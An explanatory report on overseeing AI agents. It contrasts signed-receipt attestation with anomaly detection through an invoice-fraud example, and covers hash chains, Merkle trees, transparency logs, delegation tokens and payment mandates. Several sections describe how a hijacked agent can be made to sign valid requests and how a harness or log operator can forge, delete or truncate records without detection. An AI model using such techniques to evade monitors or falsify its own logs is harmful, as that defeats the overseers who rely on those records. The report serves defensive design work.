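# Positive attestation and anomaly detection as ways of overseeing AI agents

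## Two questions an overseer can ask about an agent's action

Positive attestation and anomaly detection are two ways to oversee AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions such as sending a payment or changing a file. An overseer who relies on positive attestation accepts an action only with verifiable evidence that an authorized, recorded process produced it. An overseer who relies on anomaly detection lets actions through and searches them for unusual behavior or signs of misconduct. Positive attestation grew out of rules from the 1960s and 1970s about who could open which files on a shared computer. Anomaly detection grew out of attempts in the 1980s to find intruders who had already broken in.

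### Tool calls, credentials and logs

A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as requests to outside programs, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Each request, together with its arguments, is called a tool call. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose development kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In an example on the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026), a call to a search tool consists of the tool's name, the search term "otters" and a few lines that identify the protocol version and the program making the request. The model chooses which calls to make. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person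 always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not enforce this.

Most calls that matter also need a credential, which is a password, token or key that the receiving service accepts as grounds for acting. A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that any program with a copy can use. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. A bank that receives a shared key can tell that the caller has the key, but not which of a dozen programs is calling. *AI Identity* also notes that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision that justified it.

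Programs also keep logs, which are running records of events. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) discuss them in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft they submitted to the internet standards body IETF. They observe that a traditional log of a financial transaction typically has an entry like "payment executed" that isn't clearly linked to what the user wanted or who approved it. They add that an agent's record of its own activity may help the people running the agent, but cannot by itself serve as proof to a third party.

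An overseer who has a tool call, a credential and some logs can ask where the action came from and whether there is proof of that, and can also ask whether the action looks wrong. Neither answer determines the other. An action with complete proof of its origin may be a theft, while an agent that an employee never registered may do harmless work without any such proof.

### A tampered invoice

Suppose that a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The furniture maker is the agent's owner, the party it acts for. A software company runs the agent and is its operator. The bank whose payment system the agent calls is the receiving service. Every month a timber merchant emails an invoice, and the agent extracts the amount and the bank details and calls the bank's payment tool. This month's bill is £4,200, which is what the furniture maker expected. But a criminal has broken into the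 merchant's email and altered the invoice, which now gives a new bank account. The agent sends something like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_payment",
            "arguments": {"payee": "the timber merchant",
                          "account": "the new number on the invoice",
                          "amount_gbp": 4200}}}
```

Criminals have long done this to people. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts 2,305 invoice and mandate scams in 2025 in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), with losses of £41.3 million, or about £18,000 a case. Businesses lost £28.0 million of that, which UK Finance attributes to their regularly making large genuine payments, so that a fraudulent one is harder to spot. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for agents, describes a similar attack on AI assistants, in which an instruction hidden in the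 invoice makes the assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. The £4,200 case needs no hidden instruction, because the invoice itself is wrong and the agent copies it.

Under positive attestation, the payment would go ahead only once the overseer had the required evidence. The overseer would look for a signed record that this particular agent made the call, using a credential that covers supplier payments, and that someone entitled to approve the bill had approved it. The overseer would also want proof that the account number came from the furniture maker's supplier file or from a confirmed change to that file. The tampered payment fails this last check because the only source for the number is an email attachment. Under anomaly detection, the payment would go ahead unless something about it stood out. A detector would compare it with earlier payments to the furniture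 maker and find that the amount and the week of the month were usual, but that the agent had never paid this account before. A monitor (a program or AI model that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong) might also notice that the agent never checked the new number against the supplier file.

Either method can miss the fraud. If the bank asks only for proof that the registered agent sent the request, the payment passes, because that agent did send it. Positive attestation catches the fraud only if somebody decided beforehand to also require proof of where the account number came from. Anomaly detection can flag the new account number, but this is only weak evidence of fraud because honest suppliers also change banks.

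### Hashes, signatures and signing keys

The evidence in such records consists mostly of hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a one-line payment request or a thousand-page file into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one digit of the account number in the request gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs that share a SHA-256 hash. A company that keeps only the hash of an invoice can therefore check months later whether a file is the same invoice. However, a hash does not hide an input that has few possible values, such as an eight-digit account number, because an attacker can hash them all and see which one matches.

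A hash also doesn't show who computed it, since anyone can run the procedure. A signature identifies the signer through a signing key, a large secret number with a matching public key that the holder can give to everybody. To sign a message, the holder runs a procedure that combines the message with the secret key, and the output is the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the matching secret key signed exactly that message. The check doesn't require the secret key, so the furniture maker's agent could sign a payment request and the bank could verify it without being able to sign requests itself.

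A valid signature on the £4,200 request would show that someone or something with access to the key signed it, and that nobody has altered it since. It would not show that the account belongs to the timber merchant, that no thief had copied the key, or that anyone at the furniture maker wanted the payment. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, a signed tool call lets a verifier confirm which model issued the call, which tool and arguments it contained, and that nobody has tampered with it. But this assurance comes from the model's provider, and the taxonomy separates it from provenance (evidence of where something came from) that a third party could verify. One of its examples is the signature Anthropic puts on its model Claude's reasoning, so that Anthropic's own service can recognize the reasoning when a developer sends it back.

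Otsuka and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads mid-task and the agent starts following the attacker's instructions. The agent's token is still correctly signed, the hash of its model still matches, and every other cryptographic check passes. In the furniture maker's case, the agent would sign the fraudulent request with its own key.

Signatures on individual entries also don't show whether any entries are missing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organizations, includes a log of hashed and signed entries. In a short test, the system detected forged signatures and every kind of alteration that the researchers tried on an entry, including changes to the recorded model, time, tool and arguments. It did not detect deletions from the end of the log, because it had no record of how long the log should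 be. Someone who wanted to hide the £4,200 payment could delete the last entry and leave the earlier ones intact.

### What "attestation" means

"Positive attestation" has no fixed definition, and engineers use "attestation" alone to mean several things. In remote attestation, a verifier obtains cryptographic proof that a machine is running specific, unmodified code. Kühlewind and Birkholz use the word more broadly, for binding a statement to a cryptographic identity. In the May 2026 version of their draft, an attestation can be anything from an agent's signed assertion about itself to evidence from remote attestation, which is much stronger. An agent that signs the sentence "the owner approved this payment" has produced an attestation in the broad sense, even if the owner approved nothing.

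In this report, positive attestation means oversight that accepts an action only if there is verifiable evidence that an authorized, recorded process produced it. A company that collects signed records of everything its agents do, but never refuses an action for lack of a record, isn't practicing positive attestation.

Anomaly detection usually means searching for data points unlike the rest. Here it also covers AI monitors that read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent is misbehaving, even if the misbehavior is too common to be an anomaly in the usual sense.

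### Default deny and default allow

Positive attestation is a form of default deny, which blocks an unfamiliar action unless there is evidence in its favor, whereas anomaly detection is usually paired with default allow, which lets the action proceed unless there is evidence against it.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for default deny in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965 and which bases access on permission rather than exclusion. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses a legitimate user and people soon find out, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets someone in and may never be noticed in normal use. Default deny depends on another of the principles, complete mediation, which requires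 a check on every access to every object, because a rule against unproven payments has no effect on a payment that reaches the bank by an unchecked route.

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) addresses cases where such barriers fail. Denning argued that most existing systems had flaws, that finding and fixing them all was not feasible, and that insiders with legitimate privileges could abuse even the most secure system. The model rests on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records. It builds statistical profiles of each user's normal behavior, compares new records with them, and reports deviations.

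Saltzer and Schroeder had already considered a related idea, which they called compromise recording. They compared it to a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get at the papers but only by leaving visible damage. They wrote that computer systems rarely used the approach because a clever attacker can undo the damage and remove the records of it. The same objection applies to any agent that can edit its own logs.

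Default deny tends to block legitimate work. If the timber merchant really has changed banks, the £4,200 payment is delayed while somebody looks for confirmation. Default allow tends to miss harm, and the furniture maker may learn of the fraud only when the merchant asks where the money is. How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent.

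Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a mistaken refusal as safe because people would quickly detect it. This is only partly right for agents, because people who notice a refusal can respond in ways that leave the overseer with less information than before. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks every agent without official credentials, employees who use such agents for legitimate work move to channels outside the company's logs and policies. Otsuka and colleagues present this move as a structural consequence of strict enforcement and do not measure it, so it is unclear how much it weakens the case for default deny.

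### Rules and allowlists

Many practical oversight methods fall between the two strategies. An allowlist of known supplier accounts is default deny because it blocks payments to any other account, and it would stop the tampered invoice from being paid. But it requires no evidence about the process behind a payment, so a thief with the agent's credential could still send money to any supplier on the list. A rule that holds payments above £5,000 for review is default allow with one fixed test for suspicious payments, and it would let the £4,200 payment through. Otsuka and colleagues describe more elaborate policies, which software at the boundary of each tool applies before a call goes through. These policies can specify which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions.

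For the tampered invoice, *A2AS* suggests requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested a banking assistant with misleading notes in invoices. None of the 12 runs ended in a redirected payment, but in one the assistant had already chosen the wrong payee when it stopped to ask the user for confirmation. The safeguard then depends on the person who answers. *A2AS* acknowledges that employees cannot guarantee they will verify invoice details at scale, and a clerk with sixty confirmations to get through in a morning may well approve the new account along with the rest.

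## How signed records of agent actions are made and checked

Anyone checking what an AI agent did has to rely on records. A receipt is a signed record of one action, usually with a timestamp and hashes of the action's input and output. Its value depends on what it contains, how hard it is to change afterwards, and above all who signed it.

### The fields of a receipt

Here is a simplified receipt for the tampered payment, signed by the bank. The fields follow Sello, a receipt protocol that *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) introduces for the services that agents call.

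```
action:       tools/call
input hash:   SHA-256 of the payment request
output hash:  SHA-256 of the bank's reply
result:       success
time:         2026-11-04T10:02:15Z
agent:        an identifier computed from the agent's token
signer:       the identifier of the bank's signing key
signature:    computed from the lines above with the bank's secret key
```

The action field gives the kind of operation. Here it contains only the general MCP name for a tool call, so the payee, account number and amount are included only in the data used to compute the input hash. To confirm that this receipt belongs to the £4,200 payment, the furniture maker must hash a copy of the original request and compare the result with the input hash. The output hash links the receipt to the bank's exact reply in the same way. Hashes keep receipts small and limit what they reveal, but if the furniture maker has lost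 the request, the receipt shows only that some call succeeded.

The two parties must also hash the same bytes. A program treats `{"amount": 4200}` and `{"amount":4200}` as the same data, but the extra space changes the hash. Receipt formats therefore prescribe one way to write each record, with rules for spacing, field order and numbers.

The timestamp in a signed record comes from the signer's own clock. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) warns against relying on it where an attacker controls the machine.

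Some formats record much more. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires the tool's parameters, the identities of the person and the agent, the policy that applied, the decision, any human approval and the outcome. An IETF working-group draft on agent authorization requires less. Its minimum audit record includes the requested action but omits the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). A record with only those fields would show that the agent made a payment, but not that the account number was new.

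### Hash chains

Separate signatures can't reveal a missing receipt, so many formats add a hash chain, which ties each receipt to the one before it. In Sahu's format, each receipt after the first contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole previous line, including its signature.

If someone edits the second of five receipts, the one for the £4,200 payment, its hash no longer matches the one stored in receipt 3. The forger can update the hash in receipt 3, but that changes receipt 3's own hash, so receipt 4 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. Each changed receipt also needs a new signature, which the forger can't produce without the signing key. Removing, inserting or moving a receipt in the middle of the chain breaks it in the same way.

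Tamper-evident records are older than AI agents. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the hashes of documents in 1991 so that nobody could backdate one. Later that decade, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might eventually take over. The machine replaces its secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies the same limit to agent logs, which can protect entries written before a break-in but can't guarantee that later ones are true.

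A chain gives much less protection against its own keeper. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that sits inside an agent and writes a hash-chained file. Whoever keeps the file can delete a day's records and recompute the later hashes to produce a consistent chain. To make such changes detectable, a witness outside the operator's control can regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. An auditor with those two values from Tuesday night can tell on Friday if anyone has since shortened or rewritten Tuesday's chain. The same two values would have exposed the deletions that went unnoticed in the test of Agent Trust Infrastructure.

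### A Merkle tree with four receipts

Checking one receipt in a long chain is slow, because the checker needs every record between that receipt and a hash it already trusts. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check short. It hashes the receipts, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. In this diagram H is SHA-256 and "+" joins two hashes end to end:

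```
                  root = H(a + b)
                 /               \
        a = H(h1 + h2)       b = H(h3 + h4)
          /       \            /       \
        h1         h2        h3         h4
        |          |         |          |
    receipt 1  receipt 2  receipt 3  receipt 4
```

Let the £4,200 payment be receipt 3, and let the furniture maker already have the root from a source it trusts. To prove that the receipt is in the log, the log's operator sends two hashes, h4 and a. This is the inclusion proof, and the furniture maker checks it as follows:

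1. It hashes receipt 3 to get h3.
2. It joins h3 and h4 and hashes them to get b.
3. It joins a and b and hashes them to get a root.
4. It compares this root with the one it already has.

If the roots match, receipt 3 was in the log when somebody computed the root, and nobody has changed it since. The furniture maker learns this without seeing the other receipts, which may belong to other customers. A forger who altered receipt 3 would have to find different values for h4 and a that produce the same root, which would mean finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million receipts needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

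A log's operator also has to be able to prove that adding receipts hasn't changed the earlier ones. Suppose four more receipts arrive, and c is the root of a tree over those four. The new root is H(root + c). Anyone who kept the old root can ask for c, compute the new root and confirm that the first four receipts are still there unchanged. This is called a consistency proof, and it takes a few more hashes for other sizes.

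Agent Flight Recorder chains events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, chains the batch roots together, and posts each 32-byte result to a public blockchain. On synthetic agent workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (two conflicting versions of the log), with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and posting cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Perfect detection is expected from the mathematics, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the recorder does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it, a problem discussed in a later section.

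### Transparency logs and witnesses

A Merkle tree alone does not prevent forks. A dishonest log operator could keep two trees and show the bank the one that contains the £4,200 payment and the furniture maker the one that doesn't. Every proof from either tree would be valid. The two customers would discover the fork only by comparing roots.

Transparency logs make this comparison routine. A transparency log is an append-only public record in which anyone can detect an altered or removed entry. Most follow the model of Certificate Transparency, a 2013 specification for logging the certificates that identify websites. It lets a site's owner discover whether an authority has issued a certificate for the site to somebody else. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit evidence for AI, credits Certificate Transparency with standardizing Merkle trees, signed roots and consistency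 checks for a public system. Many newer logs add witnesses, independent parties that check that each new root is consistent with the last one and then sign it. Figuera traces this idea to the CoSi protocol of Syta and colleagues (2016). To show different histories to different people, the log's operator would need enough witnesses to sign both.

Toraman (2026) points out in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that a proof of registration in a log does not by itself let someone who holds the receipt offline rule out a fork. Ruling out a fork also requires consistency proofs and people who monitor the log.

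How many of these safeguards are worthwhile depends on who might dispute the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. A transparency log may be best for two companies that have agreed on an auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain when the parties never agreed on whom to trust.

### Who could forge a record

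All of these techniques protect a receipt after somebody has signed it, but none ensures that the receipt is true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with aider, a coding agent. An agent's harness, the program that runs its tool calls, usually writes its log too. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28. The researchers also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

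The weakest arrangement puts the signing key where the agent can use it, because text that hijacks the agent can then make it sign valid receipts for things that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) keeps the key away from the language model. The surrounding software makes each tool call and signs the receipt, so a call that the model hallucinates, such as an email search it never ran, has no receipt. However, anyone who controls that software can forge receipts. The design also uses HMAC signatures, which are made and checked with the same secret key, so a customer who could check the receipts could forge them too.

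A gateway is a separate program that the agent's outgoing calls pass through. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) places one between the agent and the tool, where it signs a record of each decision to allow or refuse a call. A hijacked agent can't forge these receipts unless it can reach the gateway's key, but the operator can forge them, and so can a thief who copies the key. In a dispute between the furniture maker and the software company over who changed the account number, the gateway's receipts would be the software company's own account of what happened. Farley tells verifiers not to count evidence inside a receipt as independent unless another party has signed it with a key that the verifier obtained elsewhere and knows the receipt signer doesn't control.

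If the receiving service signs the record, neither the agent nor its operator can forge one without the service's key. The bank, or a thief with its key, could still forge one. The bank also sees only what reaches it, so its receipt for the £4,200 would be accurate in every field but would not show that somebody had tampered with the invoice.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a second writer helps. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its environment, and compared it with the harness's own record. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. In a separate set of 115 pairs, an AI reader without the ledger flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. The researchers ran the ledger themselves, but in ordinary use the operator would often run it,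 and the furniture maker would again have to trust the operator. The model's provider might serve as an outside writer, since its stored copies of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte.

### Sello

In Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs the record of it with the service's own key. The owner has a pair of encryption keys, a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that alone can decrypt it. The agent presents an authorization token, which is a signed file, to each service it calls. Independent witnesses sign the roots of the public logs.

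The bank needs to know whose public key to use. No directory lists the owners of all agents, and if the agent simply supplied a key, a hijacked agent could supply the attacker's. Sello therefore puts the owner's public key inside the authorization token, which the token's issuer signs. Replacing the key would invalidate that signature. When the £4,200 request arrives, the bank does the following:

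1. It checks the token's signature and takes the owner's public key from the token.
2. It makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes the body of the receipt, with the hashes, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the body with the owner's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted body, together with a short readable header, using its own signing key.
6. It submits the receipt to a log that the token lists, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

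The header contains the identifier of the bank's key, the address of the log and a hash of the token. The furniture maker uses that hash to find its receipts:

1. It hashes its copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that hash.
2. It checks that each entry names the log that returned it.
3. It checks the inclusion proof against a root that the witnesses signed.
4. It looks up the bank's public key in a registry and checks the bank's signature.
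5. It decrypts the body with its private key and reads it.

A receipt counts only if it passes every check. The software company that runs the agent plays no part in making or checking receipts, so it can't alter the furniture maker's. However, an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that participate. Strangers who read the public log can't see the payment, but they can use the headers to see which service signed each entry and to group entries by token.

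#### Revoking a stolen key

Sello decides whether a key was valid by the time at which the log added the receipt, not by the date in the receipt. Suppose a thief copies the bank's signing key on Monday, the bank revokes it on Wednesday, and on Friday the thief signs a false receipt dated the previous Sunday. The log adds the receipt on Friday, after the revocation, so the furniture maker rejects it. A verifier that relied on the receipt's date would accept it, because the key was still good on Sunday. The bank's genuine receipts logged before Wednesday remain valid.

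Figuera acknowledges that this only limits the damage, since a forgery that the thief logs on Tuesday still passes. The rule can also reject genuine receipts, because services may submit them in the background. A receipt that the bank signed just before the revocation would fail if it reached the log just after.

#### The benchmark

Figuera measured Sello on an Apple M2 laptop with a mock log that ran inside the same program. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and about 1.0 milliseconds to verify. At these speeds an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. A complete signed receipt was 467 bytes long whatever the size of the request, because it contains hashes instead of the data.

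The figures include no network time and no real log, so they don't show how long a public log would take to accept entries. The cryptography takes little processor time, at least for a service with moderate traffic. A service that handled 1,000 calls a second would use almost half of one processor's time on receipts. An owner also might not be able to find its receipts in a public log, because Sigstore Rekor, the log that Sello uses as its reference, may need extra infrastructure before anyone can search it by token hash.

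#### Collusion, replay and adoption

A bank that cooperates with a dishonest operator can sign a receipt for a payment that never took place, and the receipt alone would not show that it is false. Figuera answers that many real actions involve several services, so a false record from one of them would lack matching records from the others. This check is reasonable for an agent that books a trip through an airline, a hotel and a card company, but it is of little help to the furniture maker, whose payment may involve only one service that issues receipts.

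A service can also replay an event by encrypting and signing an old receipt again, which produces a new entry that passes every check. Sello tells owners to treat receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action, hashes and time (to the second). A service could get around this rule by also changing the time, but that would be forging a receipt.

Both problems are hypothetical for now, because Figuera reported in May 2026 that no services had adopted Sello. Figuera designed the protocol and also wrote its security analysis, which is informal. Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems on four properties and found that only Sello had all four, but Figuera had designed it to have them.

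### Rival formats and their standing at the IETF

Most competing designs keep the signing key on the operator's side. According to Figuera, the agent itself signs in the Agent Passport System, the agent's platform signs in Agent Receipts, and software under the operator's control signs in Pipelock, AgentROA and Attested Intelligence. Signet is the closest to Sello because the tool's server signs its responses with its own key, but Signet doesn't publish them to a public log.

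Several designers have submitted their formats to the IETF as drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF drafts in the table below are all individual submissions, which no working group has adopted. The IETF did publish SCITT, a general architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs, as RFC 9943 in June 2026. SCITT was designed for supply chains, and some of the drafts adapt it to agents.

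The drafts differ in more than who signs the records. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign each record and an independent custodian keep the log, so the operator can't rewrite a record after submitting it but can still submit a false one. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires records of refused and failed actions as well as completed ones, and distinguishes actions the agent attempted from those whose results somebody observed. For the £4,200 payment, that would distinguish the agent sending the request from the bank confirming the payment.

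*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) has both organizations sign. The requesting organization signs its terms beforehand, the other signs a record of what it did, and each acknowledges the other's statement. The software company could not later claim that the bank had changed the account number, because the company's own signature would cover the request. If one side can't sign, the exchange may go ahead but is marked as having reduced assurance. Mih warns that attackers will prefer this route. Another IETF draft, the Delegation Receipt Protocol, has the user sign the limits of the agent's authority before it acts, so it records what the agent was allowed to do rather than what it did.

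| Design | Who signs | Who could forge a record | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | A control program beside the agent | Anyone who controls that program or its key | Revision 00, expires February 17, 2027 |
| Farley | A proxy between agent and tool | The proxy's operator or a thief with its key | Revision 03, expires March 2, 2027 |
| Toraman | The issuer that records the agent's actions | The issuer or a thief with its key | Revision 01, expires February 16, 2027 |
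| Emirdag | The operator | The operator, before submission to the custodian | Revision 00, stated expiry October 15, 2026 |
| Mih, action capsules | The party that produces the record; others may add signatures | The producer, if nobody else signs | Revision 06, expires May 28, 2027 |
| Mih, bilateral attestation | Both organizations | The two organizations together | Revision 00, July 2026 |
| Figuera, Sello | The receiving service | The service or a thief with its key | Paper of May 2026, not an IETF draft |

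According to the draft, commercial software for Macs already uses Sahu's format, and the draft lists four programs that can verify its receipts. The format is easier to deploy than Sello because the company that runs the agent can install it without the bank's cooperation. For the same reason, its receipts offer the furniture maker little protection against that company.

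## Checking that an action was authorized

A receipt can be complete and genuine even if nobody approved the payment. To stop such a payment, an overseer has to compare the request with what a person permitted, and the result depends on how detailed the permission is.

### Four grains of authorization

An overseer can check authorization at four levels of detail, from coarse to fine: who is calling, which kinds of action the caller's credential covers, which task somebody approved, and which exact parameters somebody approved. The table applies each check to the tampered invoice.

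| What the overseer checks | What the furniture maker permitted | The tampered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | This agent may use the bank's service | Passes, because the registered agent sent it |
| Kind of action | The agent may pay suppliers | Passes, because it is a supplier payment |
| Task | Pay the timber merchant's November bill | Passes, because the payee's name, the amount and the month all fit |
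| Exact parameters | Pay £4,200 to the account in the supplier file | Fails, because the account number is different |

The last check works only because the permission includes an account number from the supplier file. If the permission included only the merchant's name and the amount, £4,200, the payment would pass. It would also pass if the furniture maker had copied the account number from the altered invoice into the permission.

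Many systems don't check who the caller is. A 2025 Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, cited in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), found none with authentication, although MCP's specification already offered OAuth as an option at the time. OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access an account, and it expresses permissions as scopes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary scope such as `email.send` does not specify the task, the recipient or the content. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add the details of a single transaction. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), an IETF draft that lapsed in August 2026, proposed adding the task and its constraints to the OAuth token.

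Detail can also disappear between the approval and the check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a relation between two sets. If P is the set of effects that the user approved and E is the set that the credentials and checks allow, then E must lie inside P:

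E ⊆ P

For the furniture maker, P contains one payment to one account. If the agent holds a credential for supplier payments, E contains every payment it could make to anyone it calls a supplier.

Exact checks can reject authorized actions when one thing has two names. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that compares each argument of a tool call with what the user asked for. In a small replay test, it blocked all 20 attacks but rejected 5 of 20 harmless tasks. Those five referred to a database or an analytics service by an alias, which led to a different address from the one in the task. An exact check would likewise reject a legitimate payment to a supplier that trades under one name and banks under another.

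### Delegation from person to agent to sub-agent

An agent often gives part of its work to another agent, which then needs some of its authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires. Suppose that the furniture maker's payments agent starts a sub-agent to deal with the timber bill. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) would record the permissions as a chain of signed blocks, which looks roughly like this:

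```
block 0   signed by:  the furniture maker
          to:         the payments agent
          may:        read invoices, pay suppliers
          budget:     10,000     further delegations: 2
          expires:    30 November

block 1   signed by:  the payments agent
          to:         the timber sub-agent
          may:        pay suppliers
          budget:     5,000
          purpose:    the timber merchant's November bill
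```

When the sub-agent asks the bank for a payment, the bank works along the chain:

1. It checks the signature on block 0 with the furniture maker's public key and confirms that the permission hasn't expired.
2. It checks that the payments agent, which block 0 names, signed block 1.
3. It checks that block 1 permits nothing that block 0 doesn't, and that its budget is no larger.
4. It counts the delegations and compares the number with the limit.
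5. It checks that the request comes from the sub-agent and fits within block 1.

If the payments agent wrote "change supplier details" into block 1, the third check would fail. Anyone with the right public keys can run these checks without contacting the furniture maker. In Prakash's measurements, each delegation block took up 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. Prakash also tried 600 attacks in six categories, including attempts to exceed the permitted number of delegations, and the software rejected them all. These attacks tested whether the token rules hold, not whether an agent with a valid token behaves well.

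Systems in common use do less. OAuth's token exchange procedure can record which parties acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that it does not compute a smaller permission at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of several delegations. Without one, according to Surapani and colleagues, a request can arrive with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user behind it.

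Narrowing permissions at each delegation also doesn't limit the total that agents spend. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The bank can't detect this from signatures because each delegation chain is valid by itself. Somebody has to keep a shared count, and each agent has to reserve part of the allowance before it spends. Retries can also cause overspending. If a payment request times out, the bank may already have made the payment. An ordinary program would repeat the request with the same identifier, so the bank could recognize the duplicate, but an agent may change its plan and send a request that looks new.

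The £4,200 payment passes all five of the bank's checks. A narrow chain would cap the loss at £5,000, but the £4,200 would still go to the criminal.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign the instruction itself. The signed instruction is called a mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where working groups are continuing the specification, according to *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

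AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them. If the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each of which includes a hash of that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface" shows them to the user, who approves and signs. This has to be ordinary software with no language model in it, so that a hijacked agent can't change what the user sees.
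4. The credential provider, which holds the user's card details, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate and checks that its hash matches the checkout the merchant signed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.

A user who will be away signs an open mandate, which contains the agent's public key and sets limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted merchants. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against every limit that concerns them. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires them to treat a limit they don't recognize as a failure, which is a very strict form of default deny.

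AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign a mandate with its own key, instead of the user's, after the user approves on the company's screen. A merchant that accepts such a mandate is trusting that the company got the user's approval, much as a reader of operator-signed receipts trusts the operator.

AP2 would help the furniture maker only in part. Its *Payment Mandate* has fields for the payee's identifier, name and website, but not for a bank account number. That is enough for a card payment, because the card network has a record of where to send each merchant's money. AP2's first version is for payments of this kind, and support for bank transfers is planned. A mandate to pay the timber merchant £4,200 would not by itself stop an agent from typing the criminal's account number into a bank transfer. The merchant's signature offers better protection, because a criminal who can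 edit the merchant's email still can't sign a new checkout without the merchant's key. A signed checkout in place of an emailed invoice would have prevented this fraud.

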